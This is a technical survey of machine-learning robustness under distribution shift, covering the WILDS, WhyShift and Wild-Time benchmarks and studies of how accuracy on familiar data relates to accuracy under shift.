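Yang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Adding a warning about spurious features to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, roughly the level of guessing, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by two points. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, had a larger effect. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the shortcuts and tested it on shortcuts left out of that training. Its accuracy on the original images for the left-out shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy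 on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. With ordinary questions mixed into the training data, the figures were 64.8% on the left-out shortcuts and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

They suggest that the model learned to use the whole scene, and that some of its accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. The results are also consistent with the model having learned to avoid tempting answers in general, since the most tempting answer is wrong in every misleading example. That habit would help with new shortcuts but lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Testing the model on images from the same scenes without the misleading feature could help separate the two explanations, because a model that uses the whole scene should still answer those correctly.

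## Field data: shifts between hospitals, cameras, users and years

To measure how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital or in a later year, researchers need data from that hospital or year. Such data differ from the training data in many ways at once, so even the size of the drop can be hard to determine, let alone its cause.

### How Koh and colleagues built WILDS

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in the relevant fields to choose and adapt the ten WILDS datasets, using three criteria. The shift had to lower standard models' performance substantially. The data split and the performance measure had to reflect a realistic use of the model. The training data had to give methods a chance of learning to handle the shift, so every dataset has several training domains and records which one each example came from.

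The table shows the results for ERM in 2021.

| Dataset and task | Test data | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020-wilds: name the animal | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17-wilds: detect tumour tissue | A new hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1-wilds: identify the genetic treatment of cells | New experimental batches | Average accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
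| OGB-MolPCBA: predict laboratory results for molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4% | 27.2% |
| GlobalWheat-wilds: find wheat heads in photographs | New countries | Accuracy averaged over imaging sessions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| CivilComments-wilds: detect toxic comments | The worst group of comments | Worst-group accuracy (ID: average) | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| FMoW-wilds: classify land use | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
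| PovertyMap-wilds: estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries | Correlation with surveys, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon-wilds: predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile (ID: average) | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Py150-wilds: complete computer code | New code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

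The drops in different rows are not comparable, because the measures differ and so do the ways of obtaining the ID score.

### The size of a drop depends on the comparison

Most studies train a model on one set of domains and compare its accuracy on fresh data from those domains with its accuracy in new ones. That difference mixes two effects. Write $A(S,T)$ for the accuracy on domain $T$ of a model trained on domain $S$. Then

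$$A(S,S)-A(S,T)=\big[A(S,S)-A(T,T)\big]+\big[A(T,T)-A(S,T)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much harder the task is in the new domain, even for a model trained there. The second measures the performance lost by training in a different domain, the part of the drop that a more robust method could recover.

In GlobalWheat-wilds, the training photographs come from European wheat fields and the test photographs from North America and Australia. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where they grow close together, so some fields would be difficult for any model. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training photographs with photographs from the test fields, trained a second model on the mixture, and compared it with the original model on the remaining test photographs. They made similar comparisons for other datasets.

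| Dataset | Drop relative to fresh data from the training domains | Drop relative to a model that also trained on the test domains |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat-wilds | 77.1% to 51.2% (25.9 points) | 63.3% to 49.6% (13.7 points) |
| Camelyon17-wilds | 93.2% to 70.3% (22.9 points) | 82.9% to 71.0% (11.9 points) |
| FMoW-wilds, worst region | 57.4% to 32.8% (24.6 points) | 48.6% to 32.3% (16.3 points) |

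The second comparison probably understates the performance drop caused by the shift, because the second model has to fit both sets of domains and may be trained on few examples from the new ones. For Camelyon17-wilds, Koh and colleagues added only one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training data. The true drop at that hospital could therefore be well above 11.9 points.

An average over sites also hides large differences between them. In the second wheat comparison, the model trained only on European data lost 1.2 points on photographs from Saskatoon in Canada and 31.0 points on one set from Maricopa in the United States. A wheat breeder who used the average drop of 13.7 points as a forecast would expect far too large a drop in Saskatoon and far too small a drop in Maricopa.

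### Camelyon17: one unusual hospital

Camelyon17-wilds consists of about 450,000 small patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data for choosing settings, and the fifth the test data. Models trained with ERM correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% of patches from the fourth hospital and 70.3% of patches from the fifth.

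Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. The shift is natural because the hospitals' own practices produced the differences, but the drop at the most unusual of five hospitals is a poor predictor of the drop at a typical hospital. The drop at the fourth hospital was only 8.3 points.

The familiar-hospital score of 93.2% comes from other patches of the same 30 slides that supplied the training data. A pathologist would use the model on slides from new patients, where accuracy might be somewhat lower even at a familiar hospital. Koh and colleagues also balanced the data so that half the patches contain tumour. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, but real slides usually have far more normal tissue, so neither score estimates accuracy in a clinic.

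Even the choice of validation data changes the size of the drop. Koh and colleagues used data from the fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When they used data from the three training hospitals instead, ID accuracy rose to 98.7% and test accuracy fell to 65.8%, a drop of 32.9 points.

Accuracy at the fourth hospital was also a poor predictor of which method would do best at the fifth. CORAL, one of the two best methods on Spawrious, scored 86.2% at the fourth, slightly above ERM, but 59.5% at the fifth, almost 11 points below ERM. ERM's accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten training runs, so a single run could easily make a method look several points better or worse than its average.

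### iWildCam: rare animals and empty pictures

The 203,029 pictures in iWildCam2020-wilds come from 323 cameras in several countries. The model assigns each picture one of 182 labels, including "empty". About a third of the pictures contain no animal, so a model can have fairly good average accuracy while failing to recognize many of the rare species that conservationists most want to monitor.

For this reason, Koh and colleagues use macro F1 as the main measure. If $P$ is the share of pictures labelled "ocelot" that really show an ocelot, and $R$ is the share of ocelot pictures that the model finds, the F1 score for ocelots is

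$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 averages this score over all the labels, so a species with ten pictures counts as much as one with ten thousand.

| ERM on iWildCam2020-wilds | Macro F1 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, other days | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| New cameras, validation set | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| New cameras, test set | 31.0 | 71.6% |

On the test cameras, macro F1 fell by a third, while average accuracy fell by only 4.1 points. A developer who reported accuracy alone would conclude that the model generalizes quite well to new cameras. Which set of new cameras is harder also depends on the measure. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the share of empty pictures and in the species present.

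*Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that validation and test performance are weakly correlated on iWildCam, which makes it hard to develop models for this dataset. It also finds that developers need to choose settings separately for each measure.

Koh and colleagues randomly assigned the iWildCam cameras in WILDS to the training, validation and test sets, although Eastwood and colleagues suspected that the test cameras were not a random sample. Chance alone could still make the test set unusually hard, because the number of pictures per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494 and the test set has only 48 cameras.

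### CivilComments: a spurious correlation in natural data

CivilComments-wilds contains about 450,000 comments that readers posted under online articles. At least ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and annotators also recorded whether it mentioned any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. For each identity, the toxic comments that mention it form one group and the non-toxic comments that mention it form another. This makes 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The benchmark's score is the lowest accuracy on any group.

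Koh and colleagues split the articles at random between the training and test sets, so the comments in each set come from different articles, but there is no deliberate shift between the two sets as a whole. The shift comes from scoring each group separately, as if it were the entire test set. ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

Part of the 36-point gap comes from label imbalance rather than a spurious correlation between identity and toxicity. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and ERM was less accurate on them in general. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally during training, without using any information about identities, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Group DRO with four groups, defined by toxicity and by whether the comment mentioned Black people, reached 70.0%. That is no clear improvement given the variation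 between runs, so most of the gain came from balancing the labels.

The remaining errors do seem to come from reliance on identity. The table shows the number of toxic and non-toxic test comments for each identity, along with the results of group DRO models that balanced only the two labels. The proportions of toxic comments are similar in the training data.

| Identity mentioned | Share of these comments that are toxic | Share of the non-toxic ones that models wrongly flagged |
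|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 28% |
| White | 28% | 27% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19% |
| Male | 15% | 12% |
| Other religions | 15% | 13% |
| Female | 14% | 10% |
| Christian | 9% | 7% |

The models flag non-toxic comments about an identity more often when a larger share of the comments about that identity are toxic. We would expect this if the models treated the mention itself as evidence of toxicity. Another possibility is that comments about some identities are harder to judge, and Koh and colleagues note that annotators may disagree about them more often. They could not check this by training a separate model for each identity, because some identities have too few comments to train an accurate one. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

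A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by replacing the identity mentioned in each comment with another and checking whether the model's answer changes. That would be a constructed test, like a background swap. The natural data are still useful for choosing which correlation to test.

### Why specialized methods seldom beat ERM

Koh and colleagues also tested CORAL, IRM and group DRO. The table gives the three methods' scores on five of the datasets, on the same measures as before.

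| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020-wilds | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17-wilds | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| RxRx1-wilds | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| Amazon-wilds | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| CivilComments-wilds | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

All three methods beat ERM on CivilComments-wilds. On the other nine datasets, the only improvement over ERM was CORAL's 1.8 points on iWildCam.

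In CivilComments-wilds, unlike the other datasets, every test group also occurs in the training data. Group DRO can therefore give more weight to the groups it will be tested on, as it does on Waterbirds. On Camelyon17-wilds, it can only give more weight to the hardest of the three training hospitals, which may not resemble the test hospital. The gains from CORAL and IRM on CivilComments-wilds came from their implementation, which sampled equally from the groups. Their penalties for differences between domains contributed little, and tuning selected the smallest penalty available.

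IRM did especially badly on iWildCam. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM's penalty is inaccurate when some cameras have few pictures. Colored MNIST doesn't have this problem because its two domains are large.

These results date from 2021, and later scores are much higher. According to the WILDS website, version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight datasets but left the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so old and new scores are comparable. The top score in Wizwand's online list of results, *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, is 95.4%, from July 2024, for a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images. ERM reached 92.1% with targeted augmentation, which alters the training images in ways chosen for the expected shift.

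That is 22 points above the original ERM result, without any new training objective. It fits earlier evidence, cited by Koh and colleagues, that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Developers who know this can vary the colours of the training images. The high scores are good evidence that a model can cope with this hospital's staining, but weaker evidence about a hospital whose patients or types of cancer also differ.

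For iWildCam, the top macro F1 on Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* is 46, from December 2022. Plain ERM scored 33.3 in one rerun and 41.4 with a large vision transformer, so the choice of network accounts for much of the progress. The top score is close to the 47.0 that ERM scored on familiar cameras in 2021, but the gap between familiar and new cameras may remain, because a better network would probably also score higher on familiar ones.

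### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues looked for shifts that cause large drops in performance, so the ten datasets are not a random sample of natural shifts. They also describe several datasets they tried and rejected, which helps show what the benchmark leaves out.

BDD100K contains images from the cars of tens of thousands of drivers. Models had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, appeared in each image. A model trained on day and night images scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime hours. A model trained on images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. But other researchers had found worse results at night on the same data when models had to draw boxes around objects or outline them. Whether a shift harms performance can therefore depend on the task.

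Shifts in review data also had mostly small effects on accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Its accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower in any year than that of a model trained on the later years. In a similar test on Yelp reviews, the largest loss was about three points. The effect of testing on new Amazon product categories varied. Accuracy on clothing, shoes and jewellery was 75.2% for a model trained on four other categories and 83.0% for one trained on that category, but most categories showed a much smaller gap or none.

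The Yelp data also show that a low score for the worst users can mislead, because it may partly reflect chance. A model averaged 71.5% accuracy on new reviewers, but only 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With 25 test reviews per reviewer, chance would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1% even if the model had been equally accurate for everyone. Chance could therefore account for about 11 of the 15.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile.

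Models trained on New York's stop-and-frisk records performed much worse for some groups than for others, but there was no sign that a distribution shift caused the gap. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian whom police had stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. Performance was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of data could not explain it. Training only on the group with the worst performance did not help. In the Bronx, for example, 7.4% of the people flagged had a weapon when the model had trained only on Bronx stops, and 7.5% when it had trained on the same number of stops from all boroughs. Both figures use a threshold set to find 60% of weapons across the city. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. They stress that they oppose the policy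 and any machine-learning version of it.

Koh and colleagues also rejected a dataset with a large performance drop. The task was to predict where proteins bind to DNA, and average precision for one protein fell from 68.3% on familiar cell types to 45.0% on liver cells. Even a model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6% on them, so part of the drop came from the difficulty of the liver data. Results also varied so much between cell types and training runs that the researchers did not think they could build a reliable benchmark from the dataset.

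The criteria therefore exclude mild shifts, which fail the first criterion, and shifts that a model has no way of learning to handle, which fail the third. For example, a medical procedure might change abruptly, with no earlier data from which a model could learn about the change. The criteria are reasonable for choosing datasets to develop new methods, since a new method can't improve much on ERM where ERM already does well or where nothing could help. But they make the average drop in WILDS a poor estimate of the average drop in practice. If half of all natural shifts lowered accuracy by one point and half lowered it by 15, the average drop would be 8 points, but the average in a benchmark that kept only the harmful half would be 15.

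### When the link between inputs and label changes

Two natural shifts can cause the same drop in accuracy for different reasons. Patients at a new hospital might be older, which changes the inputs. Or they might be more likely to have a disease than patients with the same recorded symptoms at the old hospital, which changes the relationship between inputs and labels. More data about older patients would help with the first problem but not the second.

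In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied these two kinds of change in five tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as census records). They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and built the WhyShift benchmark from shifts whose kind they had measured.

To separate the two kinds of change, they compare the source and the target on inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the inputs in the source and the target, the shared distribution $S$ has a density proportional to

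$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Let $\ell_P(x)$ and $\ell_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ when the label follows the source's link or the target's. The increase in error is then the sum of three parts:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

The middle part measures the effect of changing only the link while the inputs stay fixed. The other two measure the effect of changing the inputs.

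Liu and colleagues found 169 source-target pairs with drops of more than 8 points. Their detailed results attribute more than half the drop to the changed link in 87.2% of these pairs, although their introduction gives 80%. The table shows some of their examples. The last column, $R^2$, measures how closely source and target accuracy follow a straight line across models, with 1 for a perfect fit.

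| Task and shift | Drop in points | Share due to the changed link | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

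Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the proportions of younger and older Californians, because almost all the natural shifts they examined came mainly from a changed link between inputs and outcomes. The two shifts that came mostly from changed inputs have the closest fits. Among the others, shifts that came more from a changed link do not always have worse fits, as the taxi and accident data show.

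The income example suggests why the link between inputs and label changes so often. A model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The original variables included education, occupation and working hours, but not ability to speak English. Adding that variable reduced the model's performance drop in Puerto Rico, relative to California, from 10.3 points to 2.1. People with the same education and job earned different amounts in the two places, but much of the difference disappeared among people who also had the same level of English. The apparent change in the link was largely due to a missing input. Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and a variable that helps with Puerto Rico may not help elsewhere.

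This finding may not carry over to photographs. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the same picture tends to get the same label everywhere. In tabular data, much of what determines the label may be missing. The finding also describes pairs with large drops, and milder shifts could have a different mix of causes.

A spurious correlation can break without changing the link between inputs and labels. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so a given picture has the same label in training and test. Only the inputs change under Liu and colleagues' definition, even though the correlation between background and label disappears. The link does change in Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong and colour carries extra information about the label, so the same coloured digit has a different probability of each label in the test domain. To choose a remedy, a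 developer has to know whether the model relies on an unstable cue and whether the inputs contain enough information to do without it.

### Changes over the years

A model that estimated flu cases from internet searches did very well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual number in 2013. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a benchmark of shifts over time. The benchmark has six tasks drawn from five datasets. In each task, a model trains on data from earlier years and makes predictions for later ones.

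| Task | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News category from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field from the title of a paper | 53.8% | 45.9% |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

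Like Koh and colleagues, Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They also required the change to be gradual, so that methods could learn from past trends. Because they selected for a drop, Wild-Time cannot show how often models get worse over time, and the small drops on Amazon and Yelp reviews show that some barely do.

Inputs, labels or both can change over time. Yearbook portraits change with fashion. The field assigned to a paper with a given title can also change. Work on attacks against neural networks was once classed mostly as computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A classifier that learned the earlier convention will put the later machine learning papers in the wrong field, even if it identifies their topic correctly.

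Accuracy does not always fall as the gap between training and test years grows. On the yearbook portraits, models trained on pictures from before 1970 were more accurate on pictures from 1991 to 1996 than on pictures from 1981 to 1986. A developer who extrapolated from the first test years would have expected lower accuracy in the later period.

Wild-Time's satellite images come from the same collection as those of FMoW-wilds, but the drop is only 4.0 points, compared with 16.3 points in the worst region of FMoW-wilds. This could be because Wild-Time averages over regions and its training data run up to 2015, while those of FMoW-wilds stop before 2013. Koh and colleagues found that the differences in accuracy between regions appeared only when they tested on later years. A model's yearly average could therefore stay high while the model fails in one part of the world.

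Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods and found none that was consistently better than ERM. For predicting hospital deaths, a version of CORAL adapted to time periods scored 78.0% and ERM scored 72.9%, but ERM's result varied by 9.0 points between runs. For classifying paper titles, a model trained on one year after another scored 50.3%, compared with 45.9% for ERM trained on all the years together. Training in this order gives the latest years more influence, which helps when the change is gradual. On satellite images, the same procedure scored 44.3%, compared with 54.1% for ERM.

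The main Wild-Time test splits the data once, into past and future. A second version trains or updates the model at each point in time and tests it on the next few periods. The second version is more useful to a developer who retrains every year, because their model never has to predict 30 years ahead.

### Chest X-rays: when a natural shift is also a worst case

Hospital routines can unintentionally create a cue as misleading as a swapped background. A model can use the metal token that Bell and Wang discuss to help predict pneumonia if the token's position identifies the hospital and pneumonia is more common among one hospital's X-rays than another's.

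Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 40% of those from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 5% from hospital B. The token's position in the image differs between the hospitals. A model that uses only this position, and gives every patient from A a higher risk, has an AUC of 75% on the pooled data. Within either hospital its AUC is 50%, the same as guessing, because every patient gets the same risk. Its AUC is also 50% at a third hospital that always places the token in the same position. Moving to the third hospital is a natural shift, but it is also a worst-case shift for this model because it removes the only cue the model uses.

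Adding a second hospital to the training data created this cue. A developer who combines data from several hospitals to make a model more robust might instead give it a new shortcut. Testing on held-out patients from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, but calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would.

Koh and colleagues cite several studies, including Zech and others (2018), in which models for medical images such as chest X-rays lost accuracy at new hospitals. They also cite evidence that the scanner or technician can affect a model's performance within a single hospital. Testing at another site is therefore valuable, but one new site may not be enough, because results differed between the fourth and fifth Camelyon17 hospitals.

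The chest tubes that Stanford HAI's article describes in images of collapsed lungs are a problem even if the hospital stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in an archive already have a tube, and that a model finds 95% of those but only 50% of the untreated ones. It finds 86% overall. Researchers can discover the gap from the same archive, but only if someone records which images show a tube and scores the two groups separately.

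The COVID-19 pandemic changed chest X-ray data on a much larger scale, and Koh and colleagues mention it as an example of change over time in medicine. Within a few weeks, a pandemic can change who gets an X-ray, how ill those patients are and which diseases they have. Whether this is a worst case for a model depends on what the model learned before. For example, if a hospital had used its portable scanner mainly for the sickest patients, a model could have learned to treat marks from that scanner as a sign of disease. If the hospital then started using the scanner for people with mild symptoms, the marks would become a weaker sign of disease, or no sign at all. A drop in accuracy during the pandemic would not be enough to identify this shortcut, because a model that relied on the lungs alone could also lose accuracy when the new disease looked unfamiliar. The tester would also need to compare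 patients with similar lungs whose images came from different scanners.

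## Comparisons of many models: does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

A developer usually has plenty of labelled data like the training data, but few or no labels from the place where the model will be used. If the model with the highest ID accuracy also had the highest OOD accuracy, the developer could choose a model without new labels. To find out how often this holds, researchers plot the two accuracies for hundreds of models. The answer depends on both the shift and the models plotted.

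### Plotting the line

Researchers train or download many models that share a training set but differ in architecture, size or length of training. They test each model on fresh ID data and on the OOD data, and then fit a line to the rescaled accuracies,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts accuracies to the probit scale from the theory section, which spreads out scores near 100%. With $a=0$ and $b=0.7$, for example, models with 84% and 98% ID accuracy would have about 76% and 92% OOD accuracy. Plotted on ordinary axes, such models would lie on a curve.

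The pattern first appeared when researchers rebuilt popular test sets, including those of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Models were less accurate on the new images, but plotting each model's new accuracy against its old accuracy still gave an almost perfect straight line.

### Effective robustness

If higher ID accuracy usually brings higher OOD accuracy, a new training method can look robust merely because it raises ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

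To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fit a baseline $\beta$ to models trained without any special robustness method. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that baseline,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose standard models with 80% in-distribution accuracy usually score 70% under the shift, and those with 90% usually score 82%. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy that scores 75% under the shift then has an effective robustness of +5 points, and a model with 90% that scores 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points.

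A method can raise $\rho$ while making a model worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the method causes in a given model. A useful method has to have both $\rho$ and relative robustness above zero.

Effective robustness does not directly measure how much a model relies on a spurious correlation, because it depends on the models that define the baseline. In a version of the cows and camels example, the background indicates the correct animal in 80% of the test photographs. Models that follow the background for some photographs and the outline for the rest lie on a line from 75% ID and 75% OOD accuracy to 85% ID and 80% OOD. The model that ignores the background is at the lower end of that line, so its effective robustness relative to this baseline is zero.

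Now suppose the background indicates the correct label in 60% of the test photographs, and every baseline model uses the background but sometimes misidentifies it. The baseline models' line predicts 57% OOD accuracy at 75% ID accuracy. The outline model's OOD accuracy is 75%, so its effective robustness is +18 points.

### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models on the logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale. The fit's $R^2$ rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set. It was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 on a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

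Few robustness methods lifted models above the line on these natural shifts. Success on artificial corruptions and adversarial examples predicted success on natural shifts only weakly at best. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. But more data did not always help. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below it.

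Both measures matter because a model can be above the line and still be less accurate under shift than an ordinary model. In a test that takes a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50 models.

The line also bent on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. This filtering caused the bend, so there is no reason to expect one at the same place in an unfiltered test set.

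### Where the line held in 2021

Miller and colleagues asked how far the pattern extended beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to vision transformers, and ran more than 100,000 evaluations. The table shows some of their fits on the probit scale.

| Training data | Test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
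| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-wilds | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-wilds, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-wilds, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, longer training, different settings and more training data moved models along the line but not off it. Even models trained on 1% of the data fell on the same line as models trained on all of it.

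A high $R^2$ is of limited help in choosing between two good models, because it measures scatter around the line relative to the whole range of accuracies, and these plots include very weak models. Suppose the OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an $R^2$ of 0.984, models still typically deviate from the line by 0.06, or about 1.5 percentage points for a model with 84% accuracy. Although ID accuracy would easily separate a poor model from a good one, it could not reliably rank two models that are one point apart.

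### A model of why the line appears

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory that explains both the line and some of its exceptions. Each example has $d$ measured features, normally distributed around $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has a rescaled accuracy of

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

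The shift changes the class average to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\beta$ is now the size of the movement in that direction. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

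The last term is the deviation from the line. With many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is typically about the size of $\beta/(\gamma\sigma\sqrt d)$. Miller and colleagues used 100,000 features in a simulation, which makes $1/\sqrt d$ about 0.003. Every classifier therefore lies almost exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, however it weights the features.

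The theory requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A broken spurious correlation resembles this case even without an adversary, because the shift affects a feature that the models learned to use in training. In the earlier example with a stable feature $s$ and a spurious feature $u$, only $u$ changes, and models that give $u$ more weight lose more accuracy. The deviation from the line then depends on that weight, and adding irrelevant features doesn't shrink it.

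### Where the line was weak

On Camelyon17-wilds, which tests tumour detection at a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50% and 95% at the new hospital, so some were no better than guessing. The variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so randomness in training did not fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it.

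This may be partly because the test set contains less information than its number of patches suggests. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, and OOD accuracies became more spread out. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

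Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. One possible cause, based on the theory, is that ordinary noise affects each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together. When Miller and colleagues added noise that matched how pixels vary together in the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Neither kind of noise targets a spurious correlation, so a weak linear relationship alone is poor evidence that a benchmark tests for spurious correlations.

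### How the choice of models can hide a reversal

Wenzel and others later fine-tuned many pretrained networks on many datasets and reported no case in which more accurate models were less robust. Teney and colleagues found such cases, and attribute the disagreement to which models were compared. As described in the theory section, they retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks, and saw robustness fall as accuracy rose only when they followed each network separately through training.

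Different architectures may not give enough variety, because networks trained in the usual way often learn similar features. Teney and colleagues therefore trained 24 last layers at once on the same frozen network and penalized them for being alike. For each image $x$, with features $h$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h),$$

where $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ describes how the top score of classifier $i$ responds to each feature. If two classifiers respond to the same features in the same direction, their product is large. Making all 276 pairwise products small pushes some classifiers towards features that ordinary training would have neglected. On Camelyon17, some of the resulting models had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than any that ordinary training produced.

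They also found reversals, to different extents, on four of five other datasets, this time with well-known training methods and no diversity penalty. On Waterbirds and on Wild-Time's task of classifying paper titles, they compared two points in each training run, the one with the best ID accuracy and the one with the best OOD accuracy, and found a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy both within runs and between methods.

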